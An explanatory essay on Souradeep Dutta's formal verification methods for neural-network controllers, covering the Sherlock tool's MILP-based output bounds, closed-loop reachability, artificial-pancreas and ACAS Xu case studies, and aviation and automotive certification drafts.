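# What Souradeep Dutta's Verification Methods Can Guarantee for Safety-Critical Learned Controllers

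## Learned controllers, Dutta's work and what certification asks for

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements into control commands. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They use either recorded examples of good control or reinforcement learning, which scores the network's commands and adjusts the network to raise the score. Typical uses include self-driving cars, drones and automatic insulin pumps. The network's learned behavior is stored in thousands of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way a reviewer reads a program. Souradeep Dutta, an electrical and computer engineer, develops methods for proving limits on what such networks and the machines they control can do.

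In a car that has to keep to its lane, sensors measure the car's distance from the centre line, its heading and its speed many times a second. The network receives these numbers and returns a steering angle. The car moves, and the network receives new measurements. Control engineers call the car the plant, a word they use for any physical system under control and for the mathematical model that represents it in calculations. The network and the car form the closed loop, in which each acts on the other over time.

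A neural network can look safe on its own and still be unsafe in a closed loop. Suppose an engineer shows that a network never commands more than ten degrees of steering while the car is near the centre of the road. The car may still leave the road, because a steady half degree in the wrong direction is enough. The engineer therefore also has to work out where the car can be after one second, or after ten. In *Sherlock*, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues use this case as an example of what they want to prove, which is that a car controlled by a neural network stays within a fixed distance of the road's centre and below the speed limit. Their tool, also called Sherlock, at first analysed only the network. It used output range analysis, which computes an interval containing every output the network can give for a stated set of inputs. Dutta then extended the tool to the closed loop.

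### How Dutta came to the problem

Dutta is from Kolkata, where he earned his first degree at Jadavpur University. He moved to the United States in 2016, according to the PRECISE Center's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), and wrote his doctoral thesis, "Verification of Neural Networks", at the University of Colorado Boulder under Sriram Sankaranarayanan. He spent the summer of 2017 at the research institute SRI International, co-advised by Ashish Tiwari and Susmit Jha. SRI International's *Souradeep Dutta* page lists the joint papers that followed, including the 2018 paper on output range analysis and another from that year on feedback control. In 2020 he became a postdoctoral researcher with Insup Lee at the PRECISE Center, a University of Pennsylvania group that studies embedded computing. He is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of British Columbia,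 according to the university's *Souradeep Dutta* page.

In the abstract of his talk *Towards Trustworthy AI in Cyber-physical Systems*, Dutta (2024) motivates the work by observing that almost all systems that tie computation closely to physical machinery are safety-critical, and that using a neural network in such a system makes its mistakes harder to find and its correctness even harder to prove. Testing has limits because the lane-keeping network accepts a continuum of distances, angles and speeds, while each test tries only one combination, and networks can respond badly to inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well.

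Dutta told the PRECISE Center that Sherlock had made it possible to prove the correctness of airborne collision avoidance systems, and of models for robots and the artificial pancreas. "Correctness" is too broad a term here, because a proof shows only that a particular property of a controller holds under particular conditions.

### What a guarantee is made of

For the car, the first of those conditions is the set of starting states. The proof might cover only positions within half a metre of the centre line, headings within two degrees of straight ahead and speeds up to 25 metres a second. (A proof about the network alone uses a set of inputs instead.) The second condition is the property to be proved, for instance that the car never gets more than one metre from the centre line. The third is the model of the world, here the equations that relate steering to motion. If they assume a dry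 road, the proof is still mathematically valid but guarantees nothing about the car on ice. The last is the time horizon, the length of time or number of control steps beyond which the proof guarantees nothing.

The model of the world can itself be a neural network. For the artificial pancreas, a device that regulates blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, Dutta and two co-authors trained a network to predict a patient's glucose one hour ahead from the previous three hours of glucose and insulin values. They then used Sherlock's techniques to compute insulin inputs that keep the predicted glucose in the normal range. The calculation bounds only the prediction, and clinical data are needed to determine how closely the patient's actual glucose follows it.

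### Sound, complete and over-approximate

Three terms describe how far to trust a verification method. To illustrate all three, suppose the true range of the network's steering angles, over all the inputs in question, is −3 to 4 degrees.

A method that returns the interval from −5 to 6 degrees has computed an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps others. If the engineers require that steering never exceed 8 degrees, this interval is enough to prove that the network complies. If the limit is 5 degrees, the network still meets it, but the method cannot confirm this because the interval reaches 6. The result is a false alarm, a possible violation that no input produces.

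A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. This network can output 4 degrees, so a sound method will never report that it stays within a 3.5-degree limit. The false alarm at the 5-degree limit does not violate soundness, because the method only failed to prove a true property. Random testing is unsound when treated as a proof, because ten thousand samples can all miss the input that produces 4 degrees.

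A method is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A complete method would prove the 5-degree limit and refute the 3.5-degree limit, typically by producing an input that breaks it.

Engineers would always choose a method that is both sound and complete if running time didn't matter. But Dutta and colleagues note that even simple properties of these networks are NP-complete to decide, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In the closed loop, the exact set of possible states after a single step is a union of flat-sided regions, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the controller and the plant model. Dutta and colleagues therefore enclose the whole union in one simpler shape, which can include states the system can't reach. For the output of a network,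 Sherlock keeps the overestimate within a tolerance δ that the user chooses, so a false alarm can arise only when the true extreme lies within δ of the limit.

### The assume-guarantee contract

A bound of this kind becomes useful to other engineers when it comes with its conditions attached. Dutta and colleagues propose to wrap each network in an assume-guarantee contract: if the inputs stay within stated limits, so do the outputs. Write x for the list of inputs, F for the function the network computes, and Ax ≤ b for a set of linear inequalities that fence off the allowed inputs. The contract then reads:

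for every x with Ax ≤ b, ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u.

In the car, the assumption might be that the measured distance is at most half a metre, the heading at most two degrees and the speed at most 25 metres a second. The guarantee is then that the steering command lies between ℓ and u degrees. The steering motor's designer can work from those two bounds without examining the network.

The contract's weak point is its assumption, which someone else has to guarantee. Suppose the camera software reports that the car is 30 centimetres from the centre when it is really 90. The reported number is within the limits, so the contract holds, but the car is in danger. Extending the contract back to the camera image would require somebody to write down, as inequalities over pixels, which images show a lane. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Guy Katz led a project on this difficulty, which their project page at Imperial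 College London calls "the problem of the missing spec", meaning that without a clear specification there is no firm sense in which a network is free of bugs. For images, one can prove a narrower property, that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel of a given picture varies by a bounded amount. Controllers that receive a few physical quantities suit the contract much better, since engineers can usually say what range a speed or an angle should have.

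### Later work: guarantees by design and by sampling

Since Sherlock, Dutta has also pursued guarantees that don't require exhaustively checking a finished network. A memory-consistent neural network keeps a subset of its training data, the "memories", and is built so that its outputs stay within a band of bounded width around what those memories prescribe. Dutta calls such models correct by construction and reports theoretical results for them in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert. Because the bound follows from how the network is built, it holds for every input, and no search for violations is needed. But it only limits how far the network strays from its examples, so a network trained on bad driving will stay close to bad driving. The PRECISE Center also mentions a project on verifying "black box" systems, whose insides the verifier cannot inspect. Such systems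 are usually verified statistically, by running them many times and inferring how often they fail. After 3,000 independent simulated drives without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about one in a thousand, provided that future drives come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Unlike an exhaustive proof, which allows no exceptions within its conditions, a statistical guarantee allows rare failures and may miss exactly the case an adversary would pick, but it requires far less of the system being studied. In a draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC treats statistical methods as a complement to formal ones.

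### What certifiers ask for

As of late 2026, most texts relevant to certifying a learned controller are still drafts or statements of intent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026,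 would apply this general framework to the rules for the separate aviation domains.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far published a strategy, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, whose first version came out in the summer of 2024. Unlike EASA's roadmap, it does not forecast when AI will reach the cockpit, as Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. The FAA expects its existing regulations to suffice for networks that no longer learn in service, because they require only that a system perform its intended function and that its failures be tolerable. But it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research done between 2021 and 2024, likewise recommends new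 standards and certification processes specific to AI.

The industry standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) are jointly drafting a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill that gap. Their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the responsible EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, had given the end of December. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development.

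The draft covers only networks trained on examples with known answers and frozen before use, and it goes no higher than design assurance level C. Aviation engineers assign each function one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have, from catastrophic (A) to no safety effect (E); level C corresponds to a "major" failure. The first issue therefore excludes a learned autopilot whose failure could bring down an airliner. It also excludes any controller trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left to a second issue. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control, so the standard could cover a small drone's controller if it was trained on examples.

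ISO has already published a document for road vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It sets out how a manufacturer derives safety requirements for an AI component, verifies them and assembles the evidence into an argument that the system is safe. Its ISO catalogue entry now marks it for revision.

Five demands emerge from these documents:

1. Declare the operating domain. EASA (2026) wants evidence that the system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", and the FAA wants the developer to consider every operating condition the product will meet in its lifetime.
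2. Connect the network to the requirements above it. Conventional engineers derive each low-level requirement from a higher one and trace the code back to it. Training breaks that chain, the FAA explains, because the lowest-level "requirements" are now the weights themselves. SAE International and EUROCAE name the same gap as a reason for their standard.
3. Show intended behaviour and robustness, in normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, with evidence in proportion to the risk.
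4. Fix the version. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as it was when assessed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. Each new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance, and the operator has to monitor it in service.
5. Justify trust in the tools. EASA would let a tool go without qualification, a formal finding that it is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs; a tool whose unchecked output people rely on for safety should have it. The passage concerns tools that themselves use AI, which Sherlock does not, but the reasoning applies equally to a prover whose verdict nobody checks.

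Regulators regard formal methods, the family of mathematical proof techniques to which Sherlock belongs, as a promising way to meet some of these demands, but they don't prescribe any. In an April 2023 report, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace found that formal methods can assess the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of machine-learning models for a set of key certification objectives. They demonstrated this on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings to inform maintenance crews on the ground. The network controls nothing, so the demonstration did not cover closed-loop behaviour, and the report lists the scalability of the tools as a remaining problem. The FAA says only that new assurance methods may include "criteria for choosing suitable formal methods and testing tools".

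*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. For road vehicles, ISO's specification leaves out the details of particular techniques such as deep neural networks, and slides by the engineering firm Critical Systems Labs quote it as stating that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk are not possible. A manufacturer that brings a Sherlock proof to a certifier must therefore show, without detailed guidance, which requirement the proved property serves, how much of the operating domain the input set covers, and why the tool's answer should be trusted.

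## How Sherlock bounds a network's output, and what the bound proves

An assume-guarantee contract needs two numbers, ℓ and u, that enclose every output the network can give. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, a 2018 NASA Formal Methods symposium paper by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, describes how Sherlock computes them for ReLU networks. Each neuron computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs max(a, 0), which is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is "on" when its sum is positive. As long as the same neurons stay on, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

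### The range problem

Sherlock takes a network that computes a function F, a bounded set P of inputs fenced off by linear inequalities (a polyhedron), and a tolerance δ greater than zero. It returns an interval [ℓ, u] that contains F(x) for every x in P, as the contract requires, and that overshoots by at most δ at either end:

u ≤ (true maximum of F on P) + δ, and ℓ ≥ (true minimum of F on P) − δ

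Without the limit on the overshoot, an interval from minus a billion to plus a billion would be a valid answer for almost any controller. If a network has several outputs, Sherlock bounds each one separately. The minimum of F is the maximum of −F with the sign reversed, so the method for finding the upper bound also finds the lower bound, and the rest of this section describes only the upper bound.

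### One neuron as four inequalities

Optimisation software is very good at problems in which every constraint is linear, and a ReLU is not linear because of the kink at zero. Dutta and colleagues use a standard trick to get around the kink. For a neuron with sum a and output z, they add a variable t that may only be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

z ≥ a

z ≤ a + M·t

z ≥ 0

z ≤ M·(1 − t)

If t is 0, the first two lines force z to equal a, and the last two then require a to lie between 0 and M, so the neuron is on. If t is 1, the last two lines force z to be 0, and the first two then require a to lie between −M and 0, so the neuron is off. Four such lines for every neuron, together with the inequalities for P, turn the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

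The proof depends on M being large enough. If some input in P gives a neuron a sum larger than M, neither t = 0 nor t = 1 satisfies all four constraints, so that input is excluded from the problem. The solver may then report an upper bound on the output that the excluded input exceeds. Sherlock therefore computes M by interval analysis, a quick and pessimistic estimate of how large the sums can get. An M that is larger than necessary is still safe, but it slows the solver. Solvers begin by letting t take fractional values, and with t = ½ a neuron whose sum is 0 can output as much as M/2 instead of 0, so a large M gives a poor first estimate.

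A similar encoding can handle smooth activation functions such as tanh by approximating them with straight pieces, each with an error margin. The 2018 implementation supported only ReLUs.

### Climbing and checking

One could hand the complete MILP to a commercial solver and ask for the maximum. The solver would first drop the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The answer to this relaxed problem can be too high but never too low. If some t comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem in two, one branch with t = 0 and one with t = 1, or it adds a constraint that rules the fractional answer out. It discards any branch whose relaxed optimum is no better than the best real input found so far. Good inputs found early therefore save a great deal of work, and Sherlock supplies them with a cheap local search:

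1. Pick an input in P.
2. Climb from it to an input x̂ where the local search can make no further progress. Call its output û.
3. Ask the MILP solver for any input in P whose output is at least û + δ.
4. If the solver finds one, go back to step 2 and climb from there. If it establishes that none exists, return u = û + δ.

All inputs that switch on the same neurons as the current input form a flat-sided region, inside which F has a constant slope. At each step of the climb, Sherlock computes this slope and solves a small linear program to find the best point of the region that still lies in P, then moves there. That point is usually on the region's edge, so Sherlock adds a tiny random nudge to enter a neighbouring region and continues from there. The climb stops when the gains or the steps become too small, or after a preset number of steps.

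In step 3 the solver can stop at the first input that reaches the threshold instead of searching for the best one. It keeps its search tree for the next call.

The loop always ends, and its final bound u lies between the true maximum u* and u* + δ. To see why, let u₀ be the output at the first input. Each time the solver succeeds, it returns an input whose output is at least δ above the last û, and climbing never lowers the output. Since no output exceeds u*, the solver can succeed at most (u* − u₀)/δ times. When the loop ends, the solver has shown that no input in P produces an output of u or more, so u* ≤ u. Since û is the output of an actual input in P, û ≤ u*, and therefore u = û + δ ≤ u* + δ.

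A poor local search adds rounds but doesn't make the bound unsound. Soundness does depend on the solver being correct when it finds that no input exceeds the bound, and rounding errors in real solvers could make that result wrong.

### A two-neuron example

Take a network with one input and two neurons that computes F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. Let P be the interval from −1 to 2 and δ be 0.1. The true maximum is 2, at x = 2.

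The search starts at x = −0.5, where only the second neuron is on. F rises to the left, so the search moves to x = −1, where F is 1. It can't go further left without leaving P, and F falls to the right. Local search alone would stop here, at half the maximum. The solver then looks for an input where F is at least 1.1 and finds one, say x = 1.3. F rises to the right from there, and the search reaches x = 2, where F is 2. The solver looks for an input where F is at least 2.1 and finds none, so Sherlock returns 2.1.

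Sherlock's bound exceeds the true maximum by the full tolerance, δ, whenever the climb has found that maximum, because Sherlock always adds δ to the best value it has found.

In the same example, an M that is too small makes Sherlock return a wrong bound. With M = 1, the four inequalities exclude every x above 1. In the first round, the solver finds no input that gives an output of 1.1, so Sherlock returns 1.1 as an upper bound on a function that reaches 2.

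### Proved, refuted or undecided

Suppose the safety requirement is that the output never exceeds a limit c. After Sherlock finishes, one of three things holds:

- c is at least û + δ. The requirement is proved.
- c is less than û. The requirement is refuted, and x̂ is an actual input that breaks it.
- c lies from û up to, but not including, û + δ. The run leaves the question open.

In the example, Sherlock proves a limit of 2.5, and x = 2 refutes a limit of 1.5. A limit of 2.05 is true, but Sherlock leaves it undecided. It can also leave false limits undecided. If the last climb had stopped early at x = 1.95, the solver would have found no input whose output reaches 2.05. A limit of 1.98 would then have been undecided, even though the output at x = 2 exceeds it.

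So for a fixed δ, Sherlock is sound but not complete. The user can rerun it with a smaller tolerance, and with δ = 0.01 it proves the limit of 2.05. Any δ smaller than the distance between c and the true maximum is enough to decide whether the limit c holds. Only a limit exactly equal to the true maximum stays undecided at every tolerance. The full MILP, solved to the end in exact arithmetic, would decide even that case, since its optimum is the true maximum. Sherlock gives up completeness in this case for speed. With a smaller δ, the loop may need more rounds, and the solver has to rule out inputs by a thinner margin.

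Cases that the proof leaves undecided matter little in practice if engineers leave some slack in their limits. If a steering limit's safety depends on the second decimal place, that lack of slack is a bigger problem than an undecided proof.

### Sixteen test networks

Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on 16 networks with two to four inputs and 100 to 6,845 neurons, with δ = 0.05. Some of the networks had learned simple formulas. The others chained a controller and a model of its plant end to end, several times over, so that one large network computed several control steps. The team compared Sherlock with the plain MILP, solved by the commercial solver Gurobi that Sherlock itself uses, and with Reluplex, the network solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had introduced the year before. These are six of the 16 results, in CPU time, which adds up the work of all cores:

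| Neurons | Layers | Sherlock, 23 cores | Plain MILP, 23 cores | Sherlock, 1 core | Plain MILP, 1 core | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 s | 2.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 9 s |
| 731 | 7 | 3.7 s | 7.7 s | 3.9 s | 3.1 s | 1 h 35 min |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 min 52 s | 3 min 52 s | 1 min 20 s | 36 s | 1 h 6 min |
| 3,057 | 19 | 4 h 10 min | 61 h 8 min | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | did not complete |
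| 3,822 | 24 | 72 h 39 min | 111 h 35 min | 5 h 57 min | timed out | did not complete |
| 6,845 | 127 | 2 min 51 s | timed out | 3 min 27 s | timed out | did not complete |

On 23 cores, Sherlock used less CPU time than the plain MILP on 14 networks, the same on one and more on one. On a single core, Sherlock was faster on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons, but the plain MILP was faster on eight of the ten smaller ones, where both usually finished within seconds. The local search saves more time than it takes only once the branching becomes slow.

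Bounding the 3,822-neuron network's output took 72 hours and 39 minutes of CPU time on 23 cores and just under six hours on one. Split evenly across the 23 cores, that CPU time would amount to a little over three hours of real time, so the extra cores at best halved the wait. Parallel threads work on branches that a single thread would already have discarded, and here they explored about 84,000 subproblems, compared with 30,000 on one core.

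The largest network, with 6,845 neurons, was among those solved quickly. The first climb happened to reach the true maximum, and the relaxed problem was already tight enough to certify it, so the solver never had to branch. The plain MILP, without that starting point, timed out. Neuron count alone is therefore a bad predictor of running time, which depends on how many neurons can be on for some inputs in P and off for others, and on how far the relaxed optimum lies above the true one.

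Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) isolated part of this effect in an earlier experiment, reported in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*. They generated random networks of 80 neurons with five inputs, 100 networks for each setting, and gave Sherlock 20 minutes per network. With about 5% of the weights nonzero, Sherlock solved all 100, each in at most 0.02 seconds. With half of them nonzero it solved 64, taking from 0.03 seconds to 17 minutes each, and with 95% it solved 40. At 5%, a neuron has on average half a connection to the ten neurons in the previous layer, so most signals never reach the output and there is little to search. Sherlock solved none of the densely connected random networks of 250 neurons. A certifier therefore can't infer from a claim that a tool "scales to 6,000 neurons" that it will handle a different network of that size.

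The Reluplex column covers an easier task than Sherlock's. Reluplex answers yes-or-no questions and does not compute ranges, so the team used it only to confirm the ranges Sherlock had already found. It confirmed six, always more slowly than Sherlock, and stopped with an internal error on the other ten. Those errors reflect the 2017 prototype more than the method behind it. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile compared Reluplex with Gurobi on aircraft networks. Reluplex solved all eight test questions in 2 to 93 seconds, while Gurobi solved three and reached its four-hour limit on the rest. Dutta and colleagues note that those test cases differed from theirs and were not publicly available when they wrote. Each team's tool did better on that team's problems, and neither result settles which is faster in general.

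### What an output bound leaves out

In the 2017 paper, Dutta and colleagues also trained a 500-neuron controller for a plant with three state variables, x, y and z. They used Sherlock to show that the controller's command u stays between −2.69 and 3.01 whenever each variable lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This bound does not show that the plant stays in that region, because a controller that always commanded 3 would also satisfy it. The command is the rate at which z changes, so a constant command of 3 would push z from −0.5 to 0.5 in a third of a time unit and then out of the region.

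The best-documented gap between proofs about networks and the safety of a whole system is in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. It takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of an intruding aircraft and advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. To fit the advice into aircraft hardware, engineers trained 45 networks to imitate an early version of the table. Each network has 300 neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

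Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the advice must never be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks the property applies to, in just under eight hours altogether. For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. On four networks, it ran out of time while checking how they score "clear of conflict" for a distant, slow intruder. Each property concerns a single network's output at a single moment, and Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids the collision.

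Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied that question under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method, quantized state backreachability, rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one. The analysis starts from every near mid-air collision, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally at the same altitude, and works backwards. For each set of states, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keeps the states in which the network would have given the advice needed to reach that set, and repeats. If it reaches a point outside the system's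 range of about 60,000 feet, an aircraft following the system's advice can fly from a safe start into a collision.

The search usually found such trails in less than a minute. A trail through the rounded system might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran reran the encounters from the same starting points with the original networks, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a worse one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisories turn it back. Random testing rarely finds such cases. An average of about 17 collisions occurred in 1.5 million simulated encounters when the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and most batches of that size produced none when the altitude difference was still closing.

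Bak and Tran did prove that the rounded system has no collisions in part of the operating range, when the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They had found a counterexample for the original networks at 964 feet per second. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that a reachability method verified two related open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, in closed loop. Both are notional examples inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, so the result doesn't carry over to the 45 networks that Bak and Tran studied.

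All this makes Dutta's remark to the PRECISE Center about proving such systems correct hard to accept as stated. The 2017 and 2018 papers on output range analysis and the 2019 paper on the tool report no test on such a system. The 2018 paper mentions aircraft collision avoidance only as an example of where people use neural networks. Sherlock's closed-loop results in the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), a tool comparison that Dutta co-wrote, concern a car that follows another car, a cart on a spring, a simple model of a steered car and the three-variable plant described above. Dutta and Sankaranarayanan were more modest in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a poster from the same period, which lists as an open challenge that current methods handle only very simple specifications such as input and output ranges. If the group did run Sherlock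 on the ACAS Xu networks, a range for their scores would be a property of single networks, like those that Katz and colleagues proved, and it would not rule out the encounters that Bak and Tran found.

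## Following controller and plant together over time

A verifier starts with the set of allowed initial states and computes the set of states the closed loop can reach after one control step. It then uses that set as the start of the next step and continues to the time horizon. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the closed loop is safe up to that horizon. Dutta helped develop two versions of this calculation. The 2018 version models the plant with a trained network, while the 2019 version uses the plant's differential equations.

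### A trained network as the plant

In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues model the plant with a neural network that takes the current state and command and returns the state one step later. They trained such networks on simulated data and then trained a controller for each. Since the plant and controller are both ReLU networks, connecting them in series forms another ReLU network that maps each state to the next. Sherlock can therefore bound the closed loop with the same search it uses for a controller alone.

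The team encloses each reachable set in a simple shape called a template polyhedron. The template is a list of linear expressions chosen in advance, and the polyhedron is the set of states for which each expression lies between a lower and an upper bound. For a position p and a velocity v, the template {p, v} gives boxes. Adding p + v and p − v cuts off the corners and gives octagons. The one-step operator finds the new bounds by maximising and minimising each expression over all states reachable in one step from the current set. Each maximum and minimum is accurate to within the tolerance δ.

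The k-step version chains k copies of the controller and plant into one large network and bounds the state after k steps directly from the starting set. Dutta and colleagues replaced the equations of the previous section's three-variable plant with a 300-neuron network. They then computed the reachable set from a starting box with sides of 0.05 until the whole set lay within 0.05 of zero in every variable. On seven test systems with two to four state variables, the feedback-control paper's reachable-set computations took between 7.5 seconds and 63 minutes.

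All these proofs are about the trained plant network, and they include no bound on the difference between the state it predicts and the state the real machine would reach. To extend a proof to the machine, engineers would need a worst-case bound on that difference and would have to enlarge the set of predicted states by that bound at every step. A low average error on test data is not enough, because a trajectory may pass through the few states where the network predicts badly.

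### Predicted glucose and real glucose

In the artificial pancreas, the learned part is the plant, and an optimiser chooses the insulin doses. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, describe networks that predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. The later overview of Sherlock gives this interval as an hour. One network predicts the mean. Two others predict a low and a high value, and the actual glucose should have only a small chosen probability of falling below the low value or of exceeding the high one. The optimiser looks for doses that keep the low prediction above 70 mg/dL and the high one below 210. The mean prediction was off by about 7 mg/dL on average, comparable to the sensor's error.

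The team tested the controller in simulation. For each of 15 patients from a clinical trial, they trained a second network on the patient's data and used it in place of the patient. Glucose stayed in the normal range, 70 to 180 mg/dL, 68.9% of the time. With an established physiological simulator as the patient, the figure was 92.95%. The limits on the predictions therefore did not always keep the simulated glucose in range, partly because the controller drops some limits when no dose satisfies them all. Dutta and his co-authors suspect that the stand-in network also added noise.

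A neural network can predict glucose accurately and still get the effect of insulin wrong. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) tested whether more insulin always lowers the predicted glucose when all else is equal. They took two copies of a network, raised one insulin input of the second copy by up to 0.1 units, and used a MILP solver to find the largest difference between the outputs. The paper builds on *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019), which Dutta co-wrote.

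Both a standard network and one with the structure Dutta had proposed for the pancreas failed the test. In one case, a real patient's glucose readings ended at 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Raising an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the second network's predicted glucose from 181.4 to 207.7 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues attribute such errors to meals, which are not among the network's inputs. Patients take large doses just before they eat, so insulin is correlated with rising glucose in the training data. A controller that relied on this network could give insulin to a patient who urgently needs sugar, and a proof about the predicted glucose would not expose the mistake.

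A third network, with weights restricted so that more insulin can never raise the prediction, passed the test. Its typical error was 46 mg/dL, compared with 46 and 47 for the two that failed. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* describes a more general remedy that keeps a learned model within a bounded distance of a reference model, although the real system can still differ from the reference.

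### How errors grow from step to step

Lemma 6.1 of the 2018 feedback-control paper states that after i steps, each computed bound is within iδ of the best possible one, but this is not true in general. A counterexample is the closed loop x → 10x, which a ReLU network can compute, with x starting between 0 and 1. After one step the true maximum is 10, and Sherlock may return 10 + δ. The second step then starts from a set that is δ too large. The loop stretches this excess to 10δ, and Sherlock may add another δ, so the bound can be 100 + 11δ, while the lemma allows only 100 + 2δ. After six steps the excess can reach 111,111δ. The lemma holds for a single state variable if the loop never stretches distances.

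The computed set remains sound, but it is looser than the lemma's guarantee, which can cause false alarms. Unrolling avoids this because the solver maximises over the original starting set and returns at most 100 + δ for the second step. However, unrolling makes the optimisation problem larger. Sherlock took more than 72 hours of CPU time on one such unrolled loop, a network with 3,822 neurons.

The same trade-off appears in later work. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes the build-up of error over many steps as an open challenge and suggests computing several steps at once. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows with the number of neurons that can be either on or off. That number depends on the starting set, the network's size and the number of steps. The method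 includes an approximate mode to cap this growth.

The template introduces a further error, which remains even when δ is zero. Suppose the template gives upright boxes and each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin. A square that starts upright stands on its corner after one step, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step turns this larger box, which the verifier must enclose in a still larger one. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and after ten steps it makes the sides 32 times their original length, although the true square has not grown. Adding the two diagonal expressions to the template would remove the effect in this example, but it would return in a loop that turns the state by some other angle.

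### Staying in a region forever

Most reachability proofs hold only up to a time horizon. The 2018 paper makes one claim without a time limit, that the closed loop reaches a target region T and stays there forever. The proof is by induction. Let Xₖ be the set of reachable states after k steps and Xₖ₊ₗ the set l steps later. If Xₖ lies inside T and Xₖ₊ₗ lies inside Xₖ, then the state is back in Xₖ after every further l steps.

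The printed algorithm instead requires Xₖ₊ₗ to lie inside Xₗ, a set it never computes. If Xₗ means the set after l steps, the test can pass when the claim is false. Suppose T runs from −1 to 1 and the loop takes the state from 5 to 0, then to 3, where it remains. With k = 1 and l = 2, X₁ contains only 0 and lies in T. The test passes because X₃ and X₂ both contain only 3, but the system has left T permanently. The l in Xₗ is probably a misprint for k.

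Even with that correction, the condition covers only steps k, k + l, k + 2l, .... A state that alternates between 0 and 3 satisfies the condition with l = 2, even though it is outside T at every other step. A sound test must also show that the sets at the steps in between lie inside T. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that, in general, unrolling m steps at a time gives sets only at multiples of m, so the verifier must also compute the sets for 1 to m − 1 steps.

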